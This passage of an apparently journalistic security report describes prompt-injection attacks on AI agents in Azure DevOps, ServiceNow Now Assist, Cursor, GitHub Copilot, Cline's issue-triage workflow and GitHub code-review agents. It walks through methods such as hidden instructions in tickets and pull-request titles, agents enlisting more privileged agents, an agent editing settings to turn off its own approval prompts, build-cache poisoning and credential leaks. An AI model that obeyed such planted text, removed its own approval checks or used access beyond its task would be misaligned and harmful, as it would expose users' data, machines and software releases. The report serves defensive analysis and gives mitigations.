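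The attack followed the plan Invariant had published fourteen months earlier, in May 2025. In both cases, the victim asked for routine help with a ticket, the agent's token gave access to far more than that ticket, and private text ended up where the attacker could read it. Manifold ran its test with approval prompts switched off. With them on, the reviewer could have noticed a request to start a pipeline in an unrelated project.

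The attacker needed more access than in the GitHub case, because a stranger could not have opened the pull request. But the reviewer had less chance of spotting the instructions. The owner could read the issue in Invariant's test, while Manifold's text did not appear on the reviewer's page.

Microsoft had also given the connector a defence called spotlighting, which surrounds outside text with markers so that the model can tell it apart from instructions. But the company had to add it to each tool separately, and it had done so for the tools that returned wiki pages and build logs but not for the one that returned a pull request. As a result, the connector marked the confidential wiki page as untrusted but delivered the attacker's instructions unmarked.

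Adding the missing markers would be simple, and in this respect the Azure case is more like an ordinary software fault than the GitHub case is. It would not fully solve the problem, because a model can still ignore markers in its prompt.

A Microsoft spokesperson thanked Manifold and called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk". Microsoft did not say whether it would change the code or request a CVE number. It pointed out that the attacker must already be able to write to a project, and that a second person must ask an AI tool to process the text. It advised customers to limit access to projects and to review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them.

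The attacker does need write access, which makes the attack less likely than one any stranger can start. The advice to review changes first does not stop this attack, because the ordinary page does not display the instructions. On 21 July 2026, The Hacker News checked the connector's current code and found that the pull-request tool still had no markers. At that date there was no fixed release, CVE number or public report of anyone using the attack outside Manifold's tests.

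Manifold had tested only the version of the connector that customers run on their own machines. It believed that Microsoft's hosted version had the same weakness, because the cause was in the server's code. Two weeks later, on 5 August, Microsoft (2026) said that Claude Code, Cursor and similar tools could not yet log in to the hosted version, so their users had to stay with the local one. In November, Microsoft announced on its *Azure DevOps Blog* the general release of Copilot reviews for code stored in Azure DevOps. This product is separate from the connector Manifold tested, but it means that agents will read many more pull requests on the platform.

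Customers could reduce the risk without waiting for Microsoft. In 2025, Microsoft's *Expanded GitHub Advanced Security features now generally available* announced a setting that limits the connector to chosen "domains". *Azure DevOps Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from the UK's environment department (Defra), gives work items, repositories and wikis as examples of domains and lists hidden instructions in work items among the connector's risks.

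A review agent without access to wikis and pipelines could not have carried out Manifold's attack. But domains separate content by type, not by project, so an agent limited to repositories could still read another project's code if the token covered it. The Hacker News therefore also recommends a token that covers only the project under review.

### ServiceNow: one agent enlists another

ServiceNow sells software that organisations use to handle requests to their IT departments and other internal services. Its Now Assist platform provides agents for this work. In November 2025 AppOmni, a firm that secures business software, published an attack developed by its researcher Aaron Costello. In the attack, an ordinary user wrote instructions in a ticket, and an administrator's agents carried them out.

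Costello calls this second-order prompt injection, because the instruction stays in a stored record until an agent working for somebody else reads it. The GitHub and Azure attacks also fit that description. In the ServiceNow attack, the agent that read the ticket could pass the work to a better-equipped agent instead of carrying out the instruction with its own tools.

In Now Assist, this feature is called agent discovery. When an agent cannot complete a request alone, one component, the AiA ReAct Engine, manages the exchange of information and assigns tasks, while another, the Orchestrator, searches for the agent best suited to each task. Nobody has to plan the cooperation in advance or place the agents in a common workflow.

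Discovery depends on three settings, all of which were on by default. The language model had to support discovery, and both models that customers could choose did. The agents had to be in the same team, and Now Assist automatically grouped agents into a team when an administrator deployed them to the same chat channel. Each agent also had to be "discoverable", a status Now Assist gave all agents when they were published. According to AppOmni, customers often did not realise that their agents formed a team.

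Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One read incident tickets to categorise them, and the other could read, create and change records. He also created a user who could write tickets but not open anyone else's.

This user filed a ticket with instructions in its description. When the administrator had the first agent process it, the agent followed the instructions and brought in the record-management agent. Together they read a ticket that the user could not open and copied its text into the user's own ticket. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

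ServiceNow's access rules would have blocked the user from reading the other ticket directly. They did not stop the agents, because Now Assist runs agents with the rights of the person who started the conversation unless an administrator configures it otherwise. In further tests, Costello got an agent to give a user the administrator role and to email out the contents of records. The role change is more serious because the user would keep the new rights after the agents had finished.

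In the main demonstration of second-order prompt injection, neither agent was malicious and both ran on the administrator's behalf. Only the ticket's author had few rights. An administrator might have judged the categorising agent safe because it only read tickets, but someone who injected an instruction could use the tools of every discoverable agent in the team, up to the limit of the administrator's own rights. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* summarises the finding differently, as malicious low-privileged agents recruiting higher-privileged ones.

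ServiceNow told Costello that the behaviour was intended, and updated its documentation to explain it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Costello as saying that the discovery was alarming because "it isn't a bug in the AI; it's expected behavior". Slack gave a similar answer to ServiceNow's in 2024, when it defended the search of public channels.

ServiceNow's settings have to be safe in combination, and a customer would probably not knowingly choose a combination that lets a ticket's author become an administrator. ServiceNow can justify each setting separately, because agents that cooperate can finish more tasks and an administrator's agent would be of little use without an administrator's rights. New documentation helps customers who read it and then change their settings, but the others keep the defaults.

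AppOmni recommends running any tool that changes records or sends e-mail in supervised mode, where a person reviews each action before it runs. It says the attack succeeds only if tools run without this review. It also advises customers to divide agents into small teams, each with only the tools for one job. Dividing them limits the damage an injected instruction can do, but does not stop an agent from following it.

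AppOmni has a commercial interest in the subject. On 19 November 2025 AppOmni (2025) announced AgentGuard, a product that monitors Now Assist agents for such attacks, and Costello's article promotes the product. However, customers can follow the article's two main recommendations through ServiceNow's own settings, without buying anything from AppOmni.

### Whose access the agent used

In all three demonstrations, the agent leaked the private text through the ticketing system itself, in a pull request, a comment or the attacker's own ticket, so it did not have to contact an outside website. A filter for links and images, like the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, would have had nothing to remove, and a company watching its network would have seen only traffic to a service it used every day.

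The three attackers had different levels of access. Anyone could have written the GitHub issue, but the Azure DevOps attacker was a contributor to one of the company's projects, and the ServiceNow attacker was a registered user of the system. If the agents had ignored text from strangers, only the GitHub attack would have failed. The other two attackers were allowed to file tickets, and the agents were supposed to read them.

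The damage depended on the difference in access between the ticket's author and the person whose agent read it. If the Azure attacker's own agent had reviewed the pull request, it might have followed the same hidden instructions, but Azure DevOps would have blocked it from opening the wiki page. The reviewer's agent could open the page because it had the reviewer's access. Manifold considers it normal for the reviewer to have more access, since reviewers are often more senior than the people whose work they review.

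Authorship still matters, because an attacker must be able to write something that the agent will read. But restricting who can write is a poor way to limit attacks, because ticketing systems exist so that people with different rights can write to one another, and a model cannot reliably separate one person's text from another's. The limit is better placed on the agent's access, which the service checks on every request.

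A strict solution would give the agent only the rights it shares with the ticket's author. This would have blocked all three leaks, but it would also prevent much legitimate work. For example, a reviewer may want the agent to compare a proposed change with a design document that the change's author cannot see. Invariant's limit of one repository per session and a token for a single Azure project are less strict. They give the agent the access most tasks need and let the user grant more for a particular task.

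## Cursor and GitHub Copilot: agents that could change their own settings

A limit on an agent's access works only if the agent cannot remove it. GitHub and Azure DevOps check access tokens on their own servers, out of the agent's reach. When a coding agent runs on a developer's computer, many of its limits are stored in settings files on the same disk as the code. These files determine which connectors the editor starts and which actions need approval. The agent's main job is editing files, and its editing tool can open a settings file like any other.

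Editors often keep such settings in the project folder so that a team can share them through its repository. In the summer of 2025, researchers reported demonstrations of two attacks, one on Cursor, a code editor based on Microsoft's Visual Studio Code (VS Code), and one on GitHub Copilot. In both, an injected instruction made the agent change a setting and then use the change to run commands. A third demonstration, also on Cursor, used a flaw that let someone replace a connector the user had already approved.

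### CurXecute: a Slack message that ran a command

Many MCP connectors are small programs on the user's own computer. Cursor keeps a list of them in a file, and each entry contains the command that starts the program. Anyone who can add an entry can therefore choose a command for Cursor to run. *When Public Prompts Turn Into Local Shells* (Abu, 2025) describes how a stranger could do this with a Slack message. Abu's team, Aim Labs, which also found EchoLeak, named this flaw CurXecute.

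In the demonstration, the user had connected Cursor to Slack, and the attacker posted instructions in a public channel. When the user asked for a summary of their Slack messages, the agent fetched the attacker's message too. It followed the instructions and added an entry to the list of connectors. The command in the entry only created an empty file, but the attacker could have used any command the user's account was allowed to run.

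Cursor showed the new entry as a suggestion the user could accept or reject, but it had already saved the entry to disk. Because Cursor started new connectors on the list without asking, the command ran before the user could decide. Notion AI's approval prompt had also come too late.

According to the official record, MITRE's *Cursor Agent is vulnerable to prompt injection via MCP Special Files* (2025), the gap was narrower. The agent could write ordinary project files without approval. For dotfiles, which programs commonly use for settings, Cursor asked before changing an existing file but not before creating a new one. The attack therefore worked if the project had no list of connectors yet. The accounts may differ because Abu's concerns a list in the user's home folder, while the record's example is a list in the project folder.

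SecurityWeek quotes Cursor's advisory, which says the flaw is dangerous "if chained with a separate prompt injection vulnerability". That wording makes the attack sound less likely than it is, because the attacker only needs to get the model to read text that it may follow, and doesn't need to find another programming error.

### GitHub Copilot: a setting that turned off approval prompts

Copilot's agent mode in VS Code could create and change files in the project folder without approval, and it saved every change immediately. In Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, Johann Rehberger describes how he looked for a setting in that folder that would give the agent more power and found one that turned off all approval prompts. The setting was experimental, but the ordinary version of VS Code included it.

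Rehberger put instructions in a source file and had Copilot work with the file. Copilot added the setting, which let it run commands and browse the web without asking. It then opened the computer's calculator, which researchers often do to show harmlessly that they can run code. In another demonstration, Copilot downloaded malware and connected the computer to a server from which an attacker could control it.

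The developer had allowed Copilot to edit files but not to run commands without approval. However, Copilot could remove the approval prompt with a single file edit and then run any command.

Rehberger also tried hiding the instructions from developers by writing them in invisible characters. This worked several times, but invisible instructions were much less reliable than visible ones. Models often refused to follow them, and VS Code usually displayed a warning about the characters. He argued that an attacker could also build a virus by having the agent copy the instructions into the developer's other projects.

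When Microsoft asked for more information, Rehberger found that Copilot could also write to a file of automatic tasks and add malicious connectors. Developers who use several agents face another risk, because the agents often keep their settings in the same project folder. One agent could add to the list of commands that another may run without asking. An editor that protects only its own settings would not prevent this.

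Two other researchers, Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzouk, independently found the same flaw, and Microsoft told Rehberger that it was already tracking the problem. Rehberger thinks developers should easily catch such flaws when they plan a product's security.

### MCPoison: an approval that outlived what the user approved

Cursor asked for approval the first time it found a new connector in a project's settings. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), of the security firm Check Point, report in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor recorded only the connector's name. Check Point called the flaw MCPoison.

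The attacker in their demonstration could write to a repository that the victim also used. He added a connector with a harmless command and waited for the victim to approve it. Then he replaced the command but kept the connector's name. Once the victim's copy of the project was updated, Cursor ran the new command without asking, and again every time the victim opened the project. The researchers used a command that gave them remote control of the victim's computer.

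MCPoison is not strictly a case of hijacking through injected instructions, because Cursor read the connector list and ran the command itself, without a model having to follow any. But an injected instruction could exploit the same weakness in approval prompts. If an agent could edit the command of an approved connector, Cursor would not ask the user to approve the change.

Cursor fixed the flaw in version 1.3 without mentioning it in the release notes. Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to a connector's entry, even an added space, triggered a new approval prompt.

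| Flaw | Severity | Affected versions in the official record | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurXecute (CVE-2025-54135) | 8.6 | Cursor before 1.3.9 | 7 July 2025 | Version 1.3 according to Aim Labs, 1.3.9 according to the record |
| Copilot (CVE-2025-53773) | 7.8 | Visual Studio 2022, from 17.14.0 to before 17.14.12 | 29 June 2025 | 12 August 2025 |
| MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136) | 7.2 | Cursor before 1.3 | 16 July 2025 | 29 July 2025, version 1.3 |

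AhnLab's *Cursor Security Update Advisory (CVE-2025-54135)* also gives 1.3.9 as the version that fixes CurXecute, so that is the safer one to rely on. The Copilot record has a more serious gap. GCVE's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) lists Visual Studio 2022 but not VS Code, a different program and the one in which Rehberger demonstrated the attack. A company that checked its software only against this record could have overlooked its copies of VS Code.

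The severity scores are a poor guide to which flaw was worse. In both the CurXecute and the Copilot attack, a user asked the agent for help and the agent read an attacker's text. The Copilot record counts this as a user action and classifies the attack as local, while the CurXecute record lists no user action and classifies the attack as network-based. GCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) includes two scores for MCPoison. GitHub, which issued the record, assumed that the attacker needs high privileges and scored the flaw 7.2, while the US National Vulnerability Database assumed low privileges and scored it 8.8.

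No victims appear in the records. CISA noted no exploitation of any of the three flaws, although it made these assessments between 4 and 13 August 2025, within days of publication. Tenable, a security firm, also writes that nobody exploited the two Cursor flaws before the vendor knew of them. In November 2026, the forecast from EPSS, a statistical model, was a chance of about 32% that somebody would exploit MCPoison within 30 days, higher than for 98% of catalogued flaws.

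### Approval by name and approval by hash

To prevent a swap like MCPoison, a program has to record what the user approved, not just its name. It can do this with a hash function, which turns text of any length into a short string of fixed length. The same text always produces the same string, and in practice changing even one letter produces a different one.

When the user approves a connector, the program stores the hash of the approved text. Before each use, it calculates the hash of the current text and compares the two:

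hash(current text) = hash(approved text)

If the two hashes match, the program continues. Otherwise, the text has changed, and the program blocks the connector or asks the user again. An attacker can keep the old name but cannot in practice write a new text with the same hash.

In November 2026, Wang and colleagues rebuilt the MCPoison incident offline, using invented data and a tool whose description changed after approval. A model uses a tool's description to determine what the tool does and how to use it, so an attacker can put instructions there. The attack caused harm in 15 of 16 sessions when approval depended on the tool's name, and in 0 of 16 when approval depended on a hash of the description, checked at every call.

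This difference is far too large to be due to chance. In a separate set of 30 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-luna, the attack caused harm in 27. The hash check also doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack, because ordinary code compares the two strings.

Wang and colleagues changed the description that the model read, whereas in MCPoison Check Point changed the command that started the connector. A hash of the description alone would have missed Check Point's change, so the hash should also cover the command and its options. Even then, a connector on somebody else's server could start behaving differently while its description stayed the same.

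A matching hash also doesn't show that the connector was safe when the user approved it. Wang and colleagues tested a mail connector that secretly added a recipient to each message, and GPT-5.6-luna sent mail through it in all 30 runs. *Are AI-assisted Development Tools Immune to Prompt Injection?* (Huang, Huang and Milani Fard, 2026) tested seven programs that use MCP connectors, including Cursor, with malicious instructions in tool descriptions. It found Cursor highly susceptible and rated its risk as medium to high, despite the fixes in version 1.3.

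### Later flaws in the same protections

Asking before an agent changes a settings file is an obvious repair, but several later flaws let attackers get around such checks:

- **Cursor, October 2025 (CVE-2025-59944, severity 7.3).** Cursor's check distinguished between capital and small letters in file names, but many computers do not. Geordie AI's *Technical Advisory* explains that an injected instruction could use this to change the list of connectors and run code. The flaw affected versions up to 1.6.23, and Cursor fixed it in 1.7.
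- **Copilot Chat, November 2025.** An injected instruction could get past the check on sensitive files, including the project's settings. According to VS Code's *Sensitive file editing guard bypass* (2025), version 0.32.5 fixed this by protecting newly created files in the same way as changed ones. Cursor had left a similar gap in its own protection before CurXecute.
- **VS Code and Copilot, November 2025 (CVE-2025-64660).** Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) reproduces a post whose author claims to have bypassed the fix for Rehberger's flaw. Intruder lists a severity of 5.7, while INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025) gives 8.0 and describes an attacker running code. The flaw affected VS Code before 1.106.2.
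- **Cursor, November 2025 (CVE-2025-64106, severity 8.8).** A specially made link for installing a connector could avoid the usual warning and hide the command that would run. OSV's *CVE-2025-64106* (2025) lists versions up to 1.7.28 as affected. The user still had to accept the connector, but could not see what they were accepting.

Other companies' products were also affected. The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that Marzouk had found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors over six months, 24 of which had CVE numbers. The products included Windsurf, Kiro, Zed, Roo Code, Junie and Cline, and Marzouk said that several of his attack methods worked on every editor he tested. Only some of the flaws involve settings. BeyondMachines lists one in Cursor that let an attacker overwrite the editor's settings (CVE-2025-54130) and another that leaked data through a file format (CVE-2025-49150).

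A list of protected files has to cover every file that can start a program or loosen the agent's restrictions, including files that don't exist yet and alternate spellings of file names. Rehberger would prefer that a person approve every change before the agent saves it. That would have stopped his attack, but it would also produce many more approval requests, and people tend to approve requests without reading them when there are many.

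Storing permissions where the agent cannot write is safer. For example, the agent can run under a separate account, with its permissions in a folder that the operating system lets only the user's account change. The restriction has to cover the agent's commands as well as its editing tool, because commands can also change files. This restriction would not have stopped MCPoison, where another person made the change through the shared repository. Preventing that requires tying the user's approval to the exact command and description they saw.

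## Cline: from an issue title to a tampered software release

In the winter of 2025 to 2026, an AI agent sorted new issues in the GitHub repository of Cline, an open-source coding agent with about five million installations. It ran in an automated workflow without a user, whereas a developer who uses Cursor or Copilot can at least see an approval prompt, even if it comes too late. Anyone with a GitHub account could write the text the agent read.

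On 17 February 2026, somebody published a tampered version of Cline's command-line program. It installed a second agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of people who had meant to install only Cline. Unlike the attacks on Slack AI, GitHub's connector and Cursor, this one had real victims. The intruder probably obtained the credential used to publish the release through the issue-sorting agent, although part of the evidence is circumstantial.

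### An agent that anyone could start

Cline's maintainers added the agent on 21 December 2025 to give each new issue a first response. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) reports that when someone opened an issue, GitHub started a temporary machine, and the workflow copied the issue's title into a prompt for Claude Opus 4.5. The agent could run shell commands (commands typed to the operating system) and read, write and edit files. It could also search the web and open web pages.

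The workflow used Claude Code Action, Anthropic's software for running Claude on GitHub. By default, only people who can write to a repository can start it, but Cline had changed a setting to let anyone do so. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Security*, a guide to the software, already called this setting a significant security risk and recommended it only for jobs with extremely limited permissions, such as labelling issues. Cline's agent had a similar job but far broader permissions. Tenki, which sells code-review software, writes that Anthropic's own example of an issue-sorting workflow used the same setting and that other projects copied it.

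Khan, a security researcher, tested the weakness on a copy of Cline's repository. He wrote an issue title that looked like an error notice and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. Claude installed the package in every attempt. The package contained a script that ran automatically during installation, so Claude had no chance to inspect it. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) adds that GitHub makes changes in anyone's copy of a repository available through the original's address. A stranger's package could therefore appear to come from Cline.

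An attacker could now run any code on the temporary machine, but the workflow's GitHub token, which could read the repository and write to issues, could not change the code. The only secret the attacker could access directly was Cline's key for accessing Claude. To publish software, the attacker had to get from this job into another one.

### A build cache shared by two jobs

GitHub normally runs each job on a fresh machine, so a job that builds software has to download the libraries it needs every time. A build cache avoids these repeated downloads. One job stores the files under a label, called a key, and later jobs that use the same key can retrieve them. Anyone who relies on the cached files therefore has to trust every job that can write to the cache.

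Different workflows on the same branch (a line of development within a repository) can share these files, as GitHub's *Dependency caching reference* explains. Cline's issue-sorting job ran on the main branch, as did the nightly job that published a test version of Cline at about 2 a.m. UTC. The nightly job took its libraries from the cache. The sorting job did not need the cache but could write to it.

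This allowed cache poisoning, in which an attacker stores harmful files under a key that a more powerful job will request. When that job restores the files, the attacker's code runs with the job's credentials.

GitHub does not let a job overwrite an existing cache entry, and the sorting job lacked permission to delete one. However, GitHub limits each repository's cache to 10 GB by default and makes room by deleting the entries unused for longest. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub deleted the genuine entry, then store a harmful one under the same key. GitHub made these deletions only every 24 hours until 20 November 2025, when it began making them immediately. Khan says this change let an attacker complete the operation within minutes.

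The key for Cline's libraries included a hash of the list of required libraries. The hash did not cover the stored files, so a match did not show that they were genuine. Since the list was public, an attacker could calculate the key and store anything under it.

Khan (2024), in *The Monsters in Your Build Cache*, had already described how an attacker could use the cache to move from one workflow to another. GitHub also warns about the technique in the documentation for CodeQL, its tool for finding security flaws.

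Cline's maintainers had given the sorting job few permissions on GitHub, but this could not protect the cache. GitHub explained in a public discussion that every run automatically received a credential for the cache, whatever permissions the workflow file listed.

### Nightly credentials that could publish ordinary releases

The nightly job held three publishing credentials. Two were for the VS Code Marketplace and Open VSX, which distribute extensions for code editors. The third was for npm, a public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, including Cline's command-line program.

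Cline's credentials for publishing nightly test versions gave the same access as its credentials for ordinary releases. The two extension stores tie a credential to a publisher, and Cline published its test and ordinary extensions under one identity. npm can tie a credential to a single package, but Cline used the same package for both kinds of release. Anyone who stole the nightly credentials could therefore send an update to all of Cline's users.

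Cline's own release process required a maintainer to approve ordinary releases, but someone with a stolen credential could bypass that process by publishing directly to the store or registry.

### Private reports and public disclosure

Khan discovered the flaw in late December and reported it on 1 January 2026, through GitHub's private reporting system and by e-mail. He tried three more times to reach Cline but received only a ticket number. He published his findings after 39 days.

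| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the issue-sorting agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw privately |
| 8 January, 18 January and 7 February | Khan tries again, by e-mail and in a message to Cline's chief executive |
| 28 January | An unknown person opens an issue with instructions for the agent in its title |
| 31 January to 3 February | Nightly release jobs fail in an unusual way |
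| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the agent within 30 minutes |
| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working npm and Open VSX credentials |
| 11 February | Cline says it has replaced all publishing credentials |
| 17 February | Somebody publishes the tampered release |

The main dates in Khan's post agree with those in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account (Rizwan, 2026). Both put the disclosure on 9 February. Another early account, *Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline’s Supply-Chain Compromise*, gives 7 February, but that was the date of Khan's last private e-mail.

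Cline told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable. The delay mattered because the unknown person's issue arrived 27 days after Khan's first report. If Cline had switched off the agent when Khan first reported the problem, there would have been no agent to follow the instructions in the issue.

### The credential that stayed valid

Removing the agent blocked this route of attack, but any credentials already stolen would keep working until Cline replaced them. It did so for the two extension stores, according to Rizwan, but on npm it deleted the wrong token and left the exposed one active.

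Cline's staff checked their work by looking at npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens. The page showed no active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear there.

Cline received one more warning when Khan forwarded the anonymous sender's claim. The company replied on 11 February that all earlier tokens were invalid. It had also examined every release since 21 December, including 41 versions on npm, and found no unauthorised ones. The review was reasonable evidence that nobody had published anything with the credentials, but not that the credentials had stopped working. Trying the old npm token would have revealed that it still worked.

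Snyk's timeline lists a second credential replacement on 11 February, while Rizwan says the store tokens were successfully replaced on 9 February. The npm token remained valid either way. Cline now requires staff to test that an old credential no longer works or to match its fingerprint, a short code that identifies it, instead of relying on a management page.

Cline may no longer have needed the stolen npm token. npm offers "trusted publishing", in which a chosen GitHub workflow proves its identity and receives a short-lived credential for a release. Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, reports that all earlier legitimate releases of the package had used this method. Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, concludes from the package's public records that Cline had also left the older method, publishing with a long-lived token, enabled.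 If Cline had disabled it, the stolen token would have been useless for publishing.

### Eight hours on npm

The intruder published version 2.3.0 of the command-line program at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February. It was identical to version 2.2.3 except for the version number and an added installation script that fetched OpenClaw. Cline's extensions for VS Code and JetBrains editors were not affected.

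StepSecurity, the security firm where Likhith works, flagged the release after 14 minutes. The release came from a person's account instead of the usual GitHub workflow, and it lacked the signed record that normally links a version to its source code. But it remained the current version until 11:23 a.m., when Cline published version 2.4.0. OSV's *Unauthorized npm publish of cline@2.3.0 with modified postinstall script* (2026) records that seven minutes later Cline marked the tampered version as one to avoid. The usual figure of about eight hours is therefore correct.

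The often-repeated figure of about 4,000 downloads comes from StepSecurity alone. Khan and Rizwan give no number, and The Hacker News (2026) credits StepSecurity. The figure is still plausible, because Plate counted 418,545 downloads of all versions of the package between 19 January and 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight-hour period.

Downloads can outnumber affected computers, because a build server may download the same package many times in a day and a security scanner may download it without installing it. Nobody has published a count of the computers that received OpenClaw this way. Some certainly did, and The Hacker News reports that Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

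Security firms disagree about how much harm this did. OpenClaw is a legitimate open-source agent that can run commands and read files on its owner's computer. Likhith describes it as a lasting foothold for an attacker, because its background service keeps running after a restart. But Plate found that the tampered release neither installed nor started this service, and he thought the attack was more like a prank. Likhith's warning is mostly about what OpenClaw can do once someone has set it up. Likhith also points to a serious flaw in OpenClaw versions before 2026.1.29, but the script installed the latest version.

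Rizwan writes that nobody accessed user data and that the release contained no malicious code. The official advisory rates the severity as low. OSV's *Malicious code in cline (npm)* (2026) lists the same release as malicious, which is fair because the release installs another program without permission.

The low rating fits what happened to users, but it is a poor measure of how serious the break-in was. The intruder could have used the same token to publish a version that copied passwords from every computer it reached. They could have reached many more people with the credentials for the extension stores, which Cline did replace in time.

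### What the evidence shows about the intruder

*Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) shows that the attempt against Cline began before Khan's post was published. Bargury used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity, to recover an issue that had since disappeared from Cline's repository. An account with a name resembling "github-actions" had opened it on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's disclosure.

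The issue's title closely resembled the ones Khan had used in his tests. Khan confirmed to Bargury that his test repository had been public until recently, and its issues had been visible since 2 January. The unknown person probably found the method there. Khan had reported the flaw to Cline privately, but anyone who followed his activity on GitHub could see how the attack worked.

Khan also found that, between 31 January and 3 February, a clean-up step at the end of several nightly release jobs had failed without printing anything. Such failures are rare, and Cacheract, Khan's own public tool for demonstrating cache poisoning, can cause them. He concluded that someone appeared to have poisoned Cline's cache, perhaps with his tool. He was less sure how they had got in, but considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route.

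The public evidence supports the parts of this story to different degrees:

- **Confirmed:** Cline's agent was open to injected instructions from anyone, and somebody aimed such instructions at it on 28 January. On 17 February, somebody used an npm token that Cline had failed to revoke to publish the tampered release.
- **Likely:** somebody poisoned the cache that the nightly job used.
- **Inferred:** the agent followed the instructions in the January issue, the nightly job then leaked the npm token, and the person who opened the issue also published the release.

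Bargury found that the package named in the issue would have downloaded a second script, but he could not recover that script because the account's owner had deleted it. Nobody has published a log showing Cline's agent following the January instructions, or a record of the token leaving the nightly job. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have got the token and confirms that a third party used it, but does not say how that person got it.

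*Raptor Finds Root Cause of Cline's Supply-Chain Compromise* calls the January issue the confirmed entry point, which is too strong. Bargury's fuller report expresses high confidence instead, but dates the theft of the credentials to when the issue was opened. In the attack chain Khan describes, the credentials could be stolen only after a nightly job had restored the poisoned files, and the first suspicious run came three days after the issue was opened. The same account opened more test issues in between, so one of those may have led to the compromise.

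Even so, the chain is the best available explanation. It accounts for the January issue, the strange failures, the anonymous claim to hold working credentials and the use of an npm token a week later. Khan writes only that the publisher was presumably the person who had exploited the flaw. The token could still have leaked by some other route.

The intruder's motive is also unclear. A day before targeting Cline, the same account had probed a test repository that Bargury says the software firm New Relic had set up for people who look for flaws in return for rewards. He thinks the intruder was one of them and installed a harmless program to prove a point. Even if he is right, Cline's users had not agreed to take part, so the case still counts as harm in the wild.

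### The permissions that sorting issues required

If someone opens an issue reporting that Cline crashes on large files, an agent sorting it has to read the report, perhaps look at the relevant code, add a label and post a reply. The table compares what this task needs with the permissions of Cline's agent and the job it ran in. The task did not need the permissions in bold, and removing any one of them would have stopped the attack.

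| Permission | Did the task need it? | Did the agent or its job have it? | Would removing it alone have broken the chain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start when any stranger opens an issue | Yes, to answer everyone automatically | Yes | Yes, but most reports would have had to wait for a maintainer |
| Read the issue | Yes | Yes | Yes, but the agent could not have sorted anything |
| Read the repository's code | Perhaps, to check a report | Yes | No |
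| Label and answer issues | Yes | Yes | No |
| **Run any shell command** | No | Yes | **Yes** |
| Write and edit files | No | Yes | No |
| Search the web and open pages | No | Yes | No |
| **Write to the shared build cache** | No | Yes, automatically | **Yes** |
| Change the code in the repository | No | No | The agent never had it |
| Use the publishing credentials | No | Only by way of the nightly job | The agent never had it directly |

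The shell was more important than the cache, because without it the agent could not have installed the stranger's package and the attack would have ended there. Rizwan writes that giving a model a shell in such a job is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". If Cline had blocked only the cache, an attacker could still have run code on the temporary machine and stolen the key for Claude.

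Khan recommends allowing the agent to read files and use only the GitHub commands its task requires, such as those for labeling issues. He would also remove the tools for writing and editing files. Those tools played no part in the attack chain he described, but an agent that can alter a file may be able to run code if a later step executes that file. Under these limits, an injected instruction could still produce a wrong label or a foolish reply, but a maintainer can correct either.

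Snyk also advises developers never to insert titles or other outside text directly into a prompt. Following this advice would not have helped much here, because the agent had to read the title to do its job.

Cline could also have stopped the attack by having the nightly job download fresh copies of its libraries. The job would have run a little more slowly, but it would not have restored the poisoned files. Cline made this change on the day of Khan's disclosure. It also removed its AI-powered sorting workflows and says that any future automation will have only read access and no shell.

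GitHub changed how the cache works four months after the tampered release. Under the rule in GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), if an outsider can start a job on the main branch, that job can now read the shared cache but not write to it. The announcement does not mention newly opened issues, but they fit the rule, so the same attack would probably fail today.

However, scheduled jobs can still write to the cache. For example, a project might have an agent sort the day's issues every night instead of responding to each one as it arrives. No outsider could start that job, but the agent would still read text from strangers.

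## Code review agents on GitHub: credentials exposed through pull requests

Cline's issue-sorting agent could not reach the publishing credentials directly, so an attacker had to poison a build cache first. Agents that review code on GitHub often have more direct access to credentials. The program that runs the agent needs an API key to call the model and a GitHub token to post findings. Workflows usually supply both as environment variables, which are values a program receives when it starts. If the agent can read these variables, an injected instruction can make it publish them.

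In *Comment And Control*, Guan (2026) showed that instructions injected through GitHub could make agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub expose credentials. Guan reported no victims. The title plays on "command and control", the security term for the servers through which attackers direct malware. Guan's attacks needed no such server because both the instructions and the credentials passed through GitHub.

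### Three agents and the credentials within their reach

Claude Code Security Review, Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws in pull requests, copied the title of each pull request directly into the prompt. Guan wrote a title containing instructions, and the agent ran commands that revealed an Anthropic API key and a GitHub token. The agent presented these credentials as a security finding, which the tool posted as a comment on the pull request. The credentials also appeared in the job's log, where few maintainers would notice them.

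Google's Gemini CLI Action lets Gemini work on issues, and its prompt included an issue's title, description and comments. Guan and two Johns Hopkins University researchers, Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong, planted instructions in an issue that made the agent post its Gemini API key as a public comment. The planted text included a fake section of "trusted" content, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties*. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that a text's style influences a model more than its label does.

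*Comment and Control* (Fendley, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a longer study by some of the same researchers, describes another attack on Google's action. The prompt included a warning about untrusted text, and the agent could run only a short list of commands. The attack still worked because those commands were enough to reach the credentials. Google fixed the flaw.

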